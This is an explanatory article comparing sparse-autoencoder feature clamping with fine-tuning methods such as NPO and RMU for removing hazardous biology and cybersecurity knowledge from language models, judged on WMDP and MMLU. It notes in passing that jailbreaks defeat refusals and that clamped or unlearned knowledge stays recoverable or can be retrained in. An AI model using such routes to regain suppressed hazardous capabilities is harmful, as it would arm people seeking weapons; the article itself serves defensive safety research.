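# Removing dangerous knowledge from language models: switching off internal features compared with fine-tuning the weights

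## What it means to remove a dangerous capability, and how removal is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. It began with privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company has to decide what to do about a model already trained on it. Developers now also use unlearning to make large language models less dangerous. These models are trained on virology textbooks, chemistry papers and write-ups of software vulnerabilities, and some of that material could help a person build a weapon. Developers can try to remove the dangerous ability by finding the few internal features that carry it and suppressing them, or by training the model further until it stops giving dangerous answers.

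When a chatbot gives no useful answer to a question about how to build a bomb, it may have refused. Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse such requests but leaves the knowledge in place, and people get past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to circumvent the training. Alternatively, the model may have tried to answer and produced something useless, because a change to its internals left it unable to turn its knowledge into a working answer. A model can lose harmful articulation, meaning the ability to produce a usable harmful answer, while still holding the facts. Or the model may lack the knowledge. In that case no wording of the prompt will bring it out, though a user can still paste in the missing material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem under the name "ununlearning".

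A tester cannot tell which of these has happened from the failed answer alone. The tester needs other tests, such as rewording the question, inspecting the model's internals, or training the model a little more to see whether the ability comes back.

### Activations and features

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with text. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The model splits incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. It does this in a stack of layers, each of which reads from and adds to a running activation called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream to predict the next token. A developer can therefore change the weights once, or leave them alone and alter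 the activations every time the model runs.

Altering activations precisely requires knowing what they represent. The individual numbers rarely show this, because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothesis called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. The model has more concepts to represent than numbers in its residual stream (512 and 1,024 in the two small models mainly studied), so the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

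A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, works out how strongly each feature in a large dictionary is present, and rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{\top}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder and the right-hand one the decoder. Each row of the matrix $M$ is one feature $\mathbf{f}_i$, scaled to length one; $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero; and $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training minimises

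$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

where the left term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right term penalises using many features, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. Many SAEs use separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder, the form that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives, but the principle is the same.

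A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the residual stream have only two numbers and the dictionary three features: virology $(1, 0)$, laboratory procedure $(0.6, 0.8)$ and football $(0, 1)$. Some text produces the activation $(4.2, 1.6)$. With offsets of $-1.2$, $-1.8$ and $-1.6$, the encoder returns strengths of 3, 2 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly:

$$(4.2,\ 1.6) = 3\,(1,\ 0) + 2\,(0.6,\ 0.8)$$

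Ablating the virology feature means setting its strength to zero, which leaves $(1.2, 1.6)$. Clamping it to $-10$ pushes the activation past zero, to $(-8.8, 1.6)$. The later layers then use the altered activation.

An SAE's features come without labels, so researchers infer what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by ablating it and observing how the output changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to make a following "s" less likely. They also had a language model describe each feature and then predict from the description where the feature would be active. For the first five features in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from $-0.11$ to $0.57$. A label such as "virology" is therefore a hypothesis about what a direction represents, and it may be only a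 loose fit.

### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning resumes training on a new and much smaller body of text. A loss function scores the model's behaviour on that text, and each weight moves a little in whatever direction lowers the loss. In full fine-tuning every weight can move, which is expensive for a large model. The usual economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. They freeze an original weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

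$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in the largest GPT-3 model, it holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 2, $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, and together they hold 49,152 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that a rank this low could be enough, and they cut the number of trained values across GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. The developer can add $BA$ to the weights permanently, or keep a separate copy and subtract it later. Anyone who wants to train a removed ability back in can reduce the number of trained values in the same way.

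To use fine-tuning for removal, a developer gathers a forget set, made up of texts whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should stay as it was. The loss then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget part may reward the model for predicting the forget set badly or, as in the method RMU, scramble the model's activations on that set. The retain part limits other changes to the model, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Feature-based methods also need both sets to find features that are active on dangerous text but largely inactive elsewhere.

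Side effects are the harmless knowledge, general skill or fluency that a model loses during removal, and some removal methods produce mostly side effects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried an earlier fine-tuning method called LLMU on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 59.5% on hazardous biology questions and from 58.5% to 45.2% on a general knowledge test, while the score for conversational quality fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

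### Multiple-choice proxies

The hazardous questions in that experiment come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues built and most later work uses. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors to that knowledge, related topics and components of it, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues partly checked this substitution with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to release. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

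Researchers usually measure side effects with MMLU, the general test in the Zephyr experiment. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still paired WMDP with MMLU. It also still tested small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, which are far weaker than the systems whose misuse worries people most.

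Successful removal should lower a model's WMDP accuracy to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options, and leave its MMLU accuracy unchanged. A WMDP score far below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

Comparing a model's score with the 25% expected from guessing can overstate or understate what it knows. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, so a model that knew no biology could score well above chance by picking it. To isolate real knowledge, they gave the small model Gemma 2B each question with its options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions it always got right. It scored 44.0% overall, but only 172 of 1,273 questions (13.5%)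 passed this test. Even for 39 of those 172, the model still picked the right option in every order when the researchers deleted the question and showed only the options. Conversely, a model that always picks the same letter scores near chance whatever it still knows, and after RMU the same model answered "A" on 62% of questions, against 25% before.

A deeper limit is that choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question is very different from helping someone build a weapon. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high WMDP score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine its knowledge in the order a weapon requires. Hendrycks and colleagues found a harmless example of this gap in GPT-3, which could state the rule for the order of operations but got $(1+1)\times 2$ wrong. Today's models rarely make that mistake, but the test still measures recognition of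 one fact at a time. It provides little evidence about whether a model could guide a novice through months of practical work or spot why an attempt had failed. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. That inference is reasonable for an unmodified model but much weaker after a removal method has changed the model, because the method may have left the knowledge intact and damaged only the model's ability to choose the matching letter.

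### The strict definition

Researchers in privacy have a much harder standard. Let $D$ be all the training data, $F$ the part to forget, and $\mathrm{Train}$ the training procedure, which involves some randomness. Unlearning is exact if the altered model $\Theta'$ has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without $F$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R), \qquad \Theta_R \sim \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

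Here $\mathcal{L}$ stands for a distribution rather than a loss. Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ by a small stated amount. A model's failure to answer a list of questions is no evidence for or against unlearning, because the retrained model might answer some of them.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should mean only this. They say that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and that most work on hazardous knowledge pursues suppression, refusal or the scrambling of internal representations but calls it unlearning. They object partly because a method that only blocks answers will do well on a test that counts blocked answers. They also object that "Forget how to make bombs" doesn't specify a set of documents, so somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry.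 Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, had already sorted methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression, and they put both RMU and SAE editing under suppression.

The relabelling seems accurate, but that doesn't make suppression the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues allow that suppression may be all that filtering harmful knowledge needs, and Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding answers is often enough when the aim is only to control a model's output. The strict standard also gives less protection against weapons than it appears to. Retraining a leading model from scratch is usually too expensive, and Xu, Du and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that a capability may come from training records nobody can identify. Bogen and colleagues stress that even perfect deletion of the listed documents guarantees little about the output, because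 models generalise from whatever remains. For weapons, the practical question is whether a determined person can still get the help they want.

### Dual use, and who holds the weights

Removing dangerous knowledge without losing useful knowledge is difficult because much of it is dual-use, serving both harmless and harmful ends. A description of a software vulnerability helps both the engineer who has to fix it and the attacker. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge, which may be a fairly local fact, from a capability, which draws on many facts and skills. A model might lose a specific dangerous procedure and reassemble it from harmless pieces, and removing those pieces would severely reduce its usefulness in medicine or teaching. They add that a model that no longer understands security flaws may miss them in code it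 is checking. They did not measure these effects, but early unlearning results fit their arguments. The first version of Li and colleagues' own method preserved college biology and computer science fairly well but badly damaged introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

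A developer can soften the trade-off by giving different people different models. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the full one to vetted users, such as virologists and security professionals. This works only while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. Users then only send and receive text, while the developer controls how the model runs and can clamp certain features. If the developer also sells fine-tuning, a customer could train dangerous knowledge back in, but the developer can apply unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned model.

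An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, offers no such control. Clamping leaves the original knowledge in the weights, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone with the weights can run the model without the clamp. Fine-tuning at least changes the weights that users download, but Li and colleagues concede that their method does not stop people from retraining an open model on the hazardous material.

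## The case for switching off a few features

Fine-tuning changes a very large number of weights slightly, and nobody can interpret the result. This leaves a developer unsure whether the knowledge is gone or only temporarily hidden, so Farrell and colleagues wanted a method that people could inspect. An SAE provides a list of labelled directions. The developer picks the few that seem to represent the hazardous subject, suppresses them whenever they become active, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

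The list of features to switch off can be very short. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, printed one of their edits in full as a table of five rows. Each row gives a feature, the value to force on it ($-300$) and a label, such as "references to viral RNA and its properties". A second edit has ten rows, including one labelled as concerning mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic and another cybersecurity threats. Both seem out of place in an edit meant to remove dangerous biology. The features may have been chosen by mistake, or their labels may be wrong, but a reader can spot them in a minute, which nobody could do by reading fine-tuned weights.

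The intervention is also adjustable and reversible. Let $S$ be the chosen features, $c_i$ the strength of feature $i$ on some token, $\mathbf{f}_i$ its direction and $v$ the value to force on it. The edited activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in S,\ c_i > 0} (v - c_i)\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

If none of the chosen features is active on a piece of text, the sum is empty and $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x}$, so the model processes that text exactly as it did before. The developer can change $v$ or $S$ at any time, and emptying $S$ restores the original model. One set of weights can therefore serve both the public and vetted users.

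The edit has to be a small addition to the original activation, because the SAE's reconstruction is too inaccurate to replace it. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction in one model, the loss on ordinary web text rose by 0.89, which means the model typically gave the correct next token less than half the probability it had before.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) also argue in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* that switching off features takes less computation. To find the features, a developer only has to run the model over the forget set and the retain set, with no further training. The developer can handle later removal requests by choosing more features, whereas repeated rounds of fine-tuning tend to degrade the model. Someone has to train the SAE first, which takes a lot of computation. Most of this work uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of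 SAEs that Google trained for its own small models.

### The first experiment

Farrell and colleagues worked with the chat versions of two Google models, the older Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B. For the older model, they trained their own SAE at layer 9 of 18, with about 16,000 features, of which roughly 20 are active on a typical token. For the newer one, they used a Gemma Scope SAE of the same size at layer 3. They tested removal only on WMDP biology questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the options. There were 172 such questions for the older model, and Muhamed and colleagues count 522 for the newer one.

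They measured side effects by the model's accuracy on MMLU questions and by added loss, which is how much worse the model became at predicting 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. The MMLU questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human aging, and they again kept only those the model got right in every order (97 for the older Gemma, 300 for the newer).

To choose features, they counted how often each one was active on a forget set of papers related to bioweapons and on a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They discarded any feature active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, then chose the remaining features that were most often active on the forget set. On the older Gemma, they also tried a more direct method. For each question, they estimated how much each feature raised the right answer's score above the wrong ones, clamped the 20 most influential features to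 $-20$ to see which changed the answer, and dropped those that harmed answers to unrelated questions. This method had slightly fewer side effects but risked overfitting the choice of features to the questions used. They concluded that the best way to choose features was still unclear.

The researchers studied one feature of the older Gemma, number 9163. It is active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation, with a strength of up to 10.88 on WMDP text and 2.6 on web text. They took a question on a related topic, antibiotic resistance, and forced the feature to values from 0 down to $-200$ wherever it was active. At 0, which is plain ablation, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Little changed down to $-5$. Between $-10$ and $-15$, probability shifted from the right answer to one particular wrong answer, which had a probability above 0.99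 by about $-20$. Web-text loss barely changed over this range, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to $-30$. Stronger clamps increased the loss without changing the answer.

When the researchers shuffled the options, the clamped model got 19 of the 24 orderings wrong. Five right answers is close to the six that guessing would give, so by that standard the removal worked. With other combinations of feature and question, the model got from 2 to 24 orderings wrong. As a check, the researchers clamped randomly chosen features that were also active on the question. Some of these didn't change the answer, and others changed it but did a lot of damage elsewhere. Only the biology features changed the answer without that damage.

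The near-certainty in a wrong answer is odd, though, because a model that had lost a fact should be unsure. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying information, which should leave the model guessing, and replacing it with different information, which should make the model consistently wrong. They could not say which was easier to achieve or more desirable.

### Why setting the feature to zero did nothing

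Ablation removes a feature's contribution to the activation, while negative clamping also pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Suppose the feature has a strength of 10 on some token. Ablation moves the activation by $0 - 10 = -10$ along the feature's direction. Clamping to $-20$ moves it by $-20 - 10 = -30$, and only the first third of that movement removes the feature's original contribution. On a token where the feature has a strength of 1, ablation moves the activation by $-1$ and the clamp moves it by $-21$, so the clamp makes a large change even where the subject is barely present.

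If the model had needed feature 9163 to answer the question, ablating it should have hurt performance. The simplest explanation for the lack of any effect is that the model could reach the answer without it, through other features or through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to capture. In that case, the effect comes from pushing the feature past zero, which is an injection. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that the usual SAE designs allow only strengths of zero or more. The dictionary therefore never produces a strength of $-20$, and such a value has no defined meaning in it. They propose SAEs with signed features, where a single feature can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A negative value would then have a definite meaning, although it is harder to say what the opposite of virology would be.

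Another possible explanation is that the feature matters but the rest of the network compensates for its loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed those neurons' effect, roughly in proportion to their signal. Weakening the main neurons also weakened this opposition, so the verdict changed less than the neurons' importance would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation is one arbitrary point on a scale of doses and can understate what a component does. They also found that the compensation levels off once the signal has been fully reversed. That would fit the pattern for feature 9163, where setting the feature to zero did nothing but setting it well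 below zero flipped the answer. But they studied mostly single neurons and a true-or-false task, so applying their result to SAE features for biology is a guess.

Ablation sometimes works. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment on features that models use to infer a task from examples in the prompt. Zeroing a selected set of these features together lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, compared with zeroing the same number of features with similar activity. The evidence Farrell and colleagues describe for their general finding that ablation is ineffective comes from one feature and one question. Ablating a whole set of features that can compensate for one another could well be more effective.

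### Ten, twenty and fifty features

To compare clamping with fine-tuning, Farrell and colleagues used the newer Gemma. They clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once to values between $-1$ and $-100$, and ran RMU on the same model at a range of settings. Both approaches could lower WMDP accuracy to similar levels.

Clamping lowered accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but it added less loss on web text. Clamping ten features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, while the number of features made no clear difference on MMLU. The two results may differ because the loss is an average over 50,000 tokens, most of which have nothing to do with biology. A clamp that seldom triggers will add little to that average even if it ruins the model's predictions on the few passages where it triggers.

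The researchers judged their method's side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, and thought that either SAE training or the way of intervening would have to change a great deal. Their experiment still became a standard test. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, the unlearning score is the lowest WMDP biology accuracy that an SAE can reach while MMLU accuracy stays above 99%.

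### Clamping only when a passage looks hazardous

A static clamp, the kind used in these experiments, reacts to single tokens, so a history question that mentions an epidemic can trigger it just as a virology question does. Two later teams kept the negative clamp but changed when it applies.

Khoriaty and colleagues worked with the base version of the newer Gemma and an SAE at layer 7. They looked for features common in hazardous biology but rare in safe biology, a more demanding contrast than Wikipedia. They also raised the strength at which a feature triggers the clamp, because they said features are seldom exactly zero, so a threshold of zero triggers it too often. This is surprising, since an SAE is supposed to leave nearly all of its features at zero on any one token, but a higher threshold should still reduce false alarms.

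Their simpler version clamps five features related to viruses and disease to $-300$. The other, which they call the refusal clamp, monitors ten such features without changing them. When any of the ten rises above 0.05, it sets a different feature, publicly labeled as related to refusing requests, to $-500$.

The unmodified model scored 58.6% on the WMDP biology questions. RMU brought this down to 31.5%, the five-feature clamp to 29.9% and the refusal clamp to 27.2%. On 725 MMLU questions the unmodified model scored 57.1%, and the three altered models scored 58.3%, 55.2% and 53.5% in the same order. To rank the methods, Khoriaty and colleagues defined

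$$\text{Alignment} = R_{\text{good}} \times (1 - R_{\text{bad}})$$

where $R$ is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model keeps, on MMLU for $R_{\text{good}}$ and on WMDP for $R_{\text{bad}}$. The refusal clamp scored 0.823, RMU 0.807 and the five-feature clamp 0.796. So the refusal clamp beats RMU narrowly, and only if forgetting and retention count equally. It gave up about 12% of the model's above-chance general accuracy, and RMU gave up none. The comparison also favours the clamps a little, as the team acknowledges. They chose features by contrasting hazardous with safe biology but gave RMU only Wikipedia as its retain set, so RMU may have treated biology as a whole as dangerous.

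Muhamed and colleagues got a much larger improvement with a method they call dynamic SAE guardrails, which judges a whole passage before touching any of it. It first scores each feature by how strongly it responds to the two kinds of text:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[c_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[c_i^2]}$$

For biology it keeps the 5% of features with the highest ratio, about 800 out of 16,000, and from those takes the 20 with the largest average squared strength on the forget set. For each incoming passage $x$ it then computes

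$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

and compares the result with a threshold $\tau$, set so that 95% of the retain passages fall at or below it. Above the threshold, the method forces all 20 features to $-500$ on every token of the passage. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.20. A 40-token virology question that activates the chosen features on 14 tokens has $\rho = 0.35$, so the guardrail intervenes. A 40-token history question that mentions an epidemic once has $\rho = 0.025$, so the guardrail leaves it unchanged, although a static clamp would have altered it.

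The team tested this on the chat version of the newer Gemma. They counted only questions that the unmodified model got right in every order of the answer choices, so it scores 100% by construction. For each method, they report the setting that lowered WMDP accuracy most while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU after biology removal | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU after cybersecurity removal |
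|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Static clamping | 59.22% | 99.03% | 52.73% | 99.19% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 99.47% | 88.00% | 99.19% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.64% | 99.34% | 26.74% | 99.73% |

The guardrails also preserved conversational quality, which scored 7.78 after the biology removal, compared with 7.36 for the original model. Muhamed and colleagues attribute RMU's poor result on cybersecurity to the small forget set, so the result probably reflects the experiment more than RMU itself.

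Most of the improvement over static clamping seems to come from the gate. Static clamping of the same features also removed the biology answers when the clamps were stronger than $-100$, but it lowered MMLU accuracy. With the gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%. The new way of scoring features helped less, cutting WMDP accuracy by a further 8% on average. The threshold is a compromise, because setting it above the 95th percentile let more hazardous questions through, while setting it below the 90th worsened answers to more of the harmless ones. The method slowed the model by 3.6% to 7.3%, almost entirely because of running the SAE.

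These results come from a model with two billion parameters, and Muhamed and colleagues leave larger models to future work. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a later, related method that steers activations away from the hazardous material without changing any weights. On the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr, this method lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to chance, and MMLU accuracy only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

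### Removal or a built-in classifier

Farrell and colleagues worried that the only useful part of a clamp might be the SAE's encoder, which would detect biology. The clamp would then push the activation so far outside its normal range that the later layers could not process it. If so, the clamp breaks the model whenever the topic comes up, rather than removing particular knowledge.

To test the objection that any disruptive push would work just as well, the researchers kept the encoder and replaced each chosen feature's direction with that of a random feature. On the newer Gemma, much of the unlearning disappeared and the loss on web text was higher. On the older Gemma, the random directions worked as well as the real ones. The two tests also differed in the layer, the SAE and how the team chose the features, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

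The later methods look more like classifiers than the original did. The refusal clamp is close to a practical version of the random-direction experiment, since the feature it pushes has nothing to do with biology. If the feature is labelled correctly, pushing it far below zero should make refusals less likely, so the method presumably works by disrupting the model. In a small adversarial test on a single question, both the clamped model and the RMU model produced gibberish, which is consistent with disruption.

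Muhamed and colleagues call their gate a classifier. Their mathematical case for ranking features by squared strength assumes that features are set to zero, so stronger features change more. When features are set to $-500$ instead, strength makes little difference, since a feature with strength 10 moves by 510 and one with strength 1 moves by 501. Even an inactive feature moves by 500 in a flagged passage. The size of the change barely depends on what the token contains, so nearly all the selectivity comes from the decision to intervene.

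If the user gets no dangerous help either way, this may not matter much to a company that runs the model on its own machines. A detector that reads the model's own activations, slows it by a few percent and comes with a list of what sets it off is useful. People can still inspect the change, as the argument for features claimed, but the objection defeats the claim that switching features off gives more confidence that the knowledge has gone. When a passage falls below the threshold, the original model processes it with all its knowledge. Even when run-time clamping does intervene, it leaves the underlying knowledge intact, as *CRISP* (2025) notes. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) found that 90 of 91 WMDP biology answers suppressed by a clamp were still recoverable while the clamp stayed on.

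A classifier must also be judged by its false alarms, and the most important ones here would be on legitimate biology. The published side-effect scores barely measure those. Farrell and colleagues deliberately picked MMLU subjects unrelated to biology. Muhamed and colleagues used the same four subjects for their biology test and replaced computer science with college biology for their cybersecurity test, so both tests left out the closest harmless subject. Human aging, the closest of the original four subjects to biology, was the only one where their method lowered accuracy, to 97.62%.

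Another experiment by Muhamed and colleagues makes the gap more worrying. They picked 20 features by searching the public labels for the word "Biology", without using the forget and retain sets. The matching labels covered cell functions, genetics and laboratory techniques in general. With a suitable threshold, these features still beat both RMU and static clamping on the same test. They present this as a strength because it shows that a developer can work from labels alone. But it also shows that a method could do very well on this test by degrading answers to any question about biology.

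Some evidence from a different subject suggests that the gate can make finer distinctions than that. In a copyright test, Muhamed and colleagues trained the newer Gemma on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove its knowledge of the books while keeping its knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about the same characters. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.90 to 1.79, and the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.28 to 37.10. If twenty features can separate a novel from an encyclopedia about it, they might also separate weapons-related virology from the virology that a medical student needs. But the books and the encyclopedia also differ in style, which may make them easier to tell apart than two papers on the same virus.

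## The case for fine-tuning the weights

Fine-tuning doesn't require anyone to choose the right features, as clamping does. The developer supplies a forget set and a loss, and training finds which weights to change, so nobody has to know how the model represents virology, or whether it has a virology feature at all. The forget set also doesn't have to cover everything the model should lose. Li and colleagues trained on related papers rather than the WMDP questions because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject using only a limited sample of it.

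Fine-tuning may also work better on knowledge that is spread across many components. When Farrell and colleagues set one biology feature to zero, the model still answered correctly, presumably by using other components. A training loss measures the combined effect of all the components. If a second component makes up for changes to the first, the loss stays high and the next training step changes the second component as well.

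An experiment in *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some support. It tested two ways of using a direction in activation space that represents truthfulness. Adding the direction to the activations each time the model ran either left WMDP and MMLU accuracy unchanged or lowered both. Training the weights of Zephyr-7B to shift the activations along the same direction on hazardous text lowered average WMDP accuracy on biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 54.9%. The run-time version had no gate, so the experiment is not evidence against methods like the dynamic guardrails. But the trained model learned when to apply the shift without anyone designing a detector.

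Finally, fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so the altered model needs no SAE and runs at its original speed. People who download it cannot simply leave the edit out, though further training may restore the dangerous knowledge.

### Gradient ascent and its repairs

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write it as minimising

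$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the text $x$. The hope is that this roughly undoes the original training on those texts.

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting a passage's probability from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers the loss by 2.3. Cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million lowers the loss by another 2.3, even though the model had already stopped producing the passage. Zhang and colleagues show the effect on a simple classifier. If $p$ is the probability of the correct label and $x$ is the input, the gradient for that label's weights is $(1-p)\,x$. As $p$ approaches zero, the gradient approaches $x$, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the one before. A language model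 uses the same weights for other subjects, so it gets worse at those too.

TOFU is a benchmark built from biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Using gradient ascent to remove 5% of these authors quickly reduced the model's usefulness on everything else to zero, and it began to produce gibberish. The forgetting score also rose only briefly before it fell, because it compares the model with one retrained without those biographies, which still writes sensible sentences.

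The obvious fix is to add a retain loss, usually the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. This combination, called gradient difference, slows the damage, but the forget term still has no lower limit, and the two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe several attempts to manage this conflict, such as scaling the two gradients to equal length before combining them.

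Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forget part itself. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected ones. Let $r$ be the probability of a forget text under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

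and it cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that each text gets the same push as under gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. With $\beta = 1$, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the text has become ten times less probable, and 0.02 once it has become a hundred times less probable. Training therefore mostly stops pushing on texts that the model has already lost. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly, and on TOFU it was the first approach to give reasonable results when half of the data had to go.

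NPO seems to work less well on dangerous knowledge. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on WMDP biology, using Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. Gradient ascent and related methods, including NPO, badly damaged general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models trained with these methods chose it more often than the others did, which could be mistaken for success. But these models had mostly learned to avoid the letters A to D, and they chose the fifth option about as often when it was a sentence about liking the weather in California. When the position of the extra option varied, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

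Dang and colleagues got better results from NPO, which lowered MMLU accuracy slightly less than their own method did. They paired NPO with a retain loss and measured general ability in that comparison only with MMLU, while Gu and colleagues also tested question answering and instruction following. Much of the damage may not show up on a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

### RMU

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of output probabilities. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces a meaningless activation at one chosen layer, while other text produces the same activation as before:

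$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\big\|M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\big\|M_\theta(x) - M_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $M_\theta(x)$ is the chosen layer's activation in the model being trained, and $M_0(x)$ is the same layer's activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and a random direction, $c$ sets the activations' target distance along $\mathbf{u}$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss.

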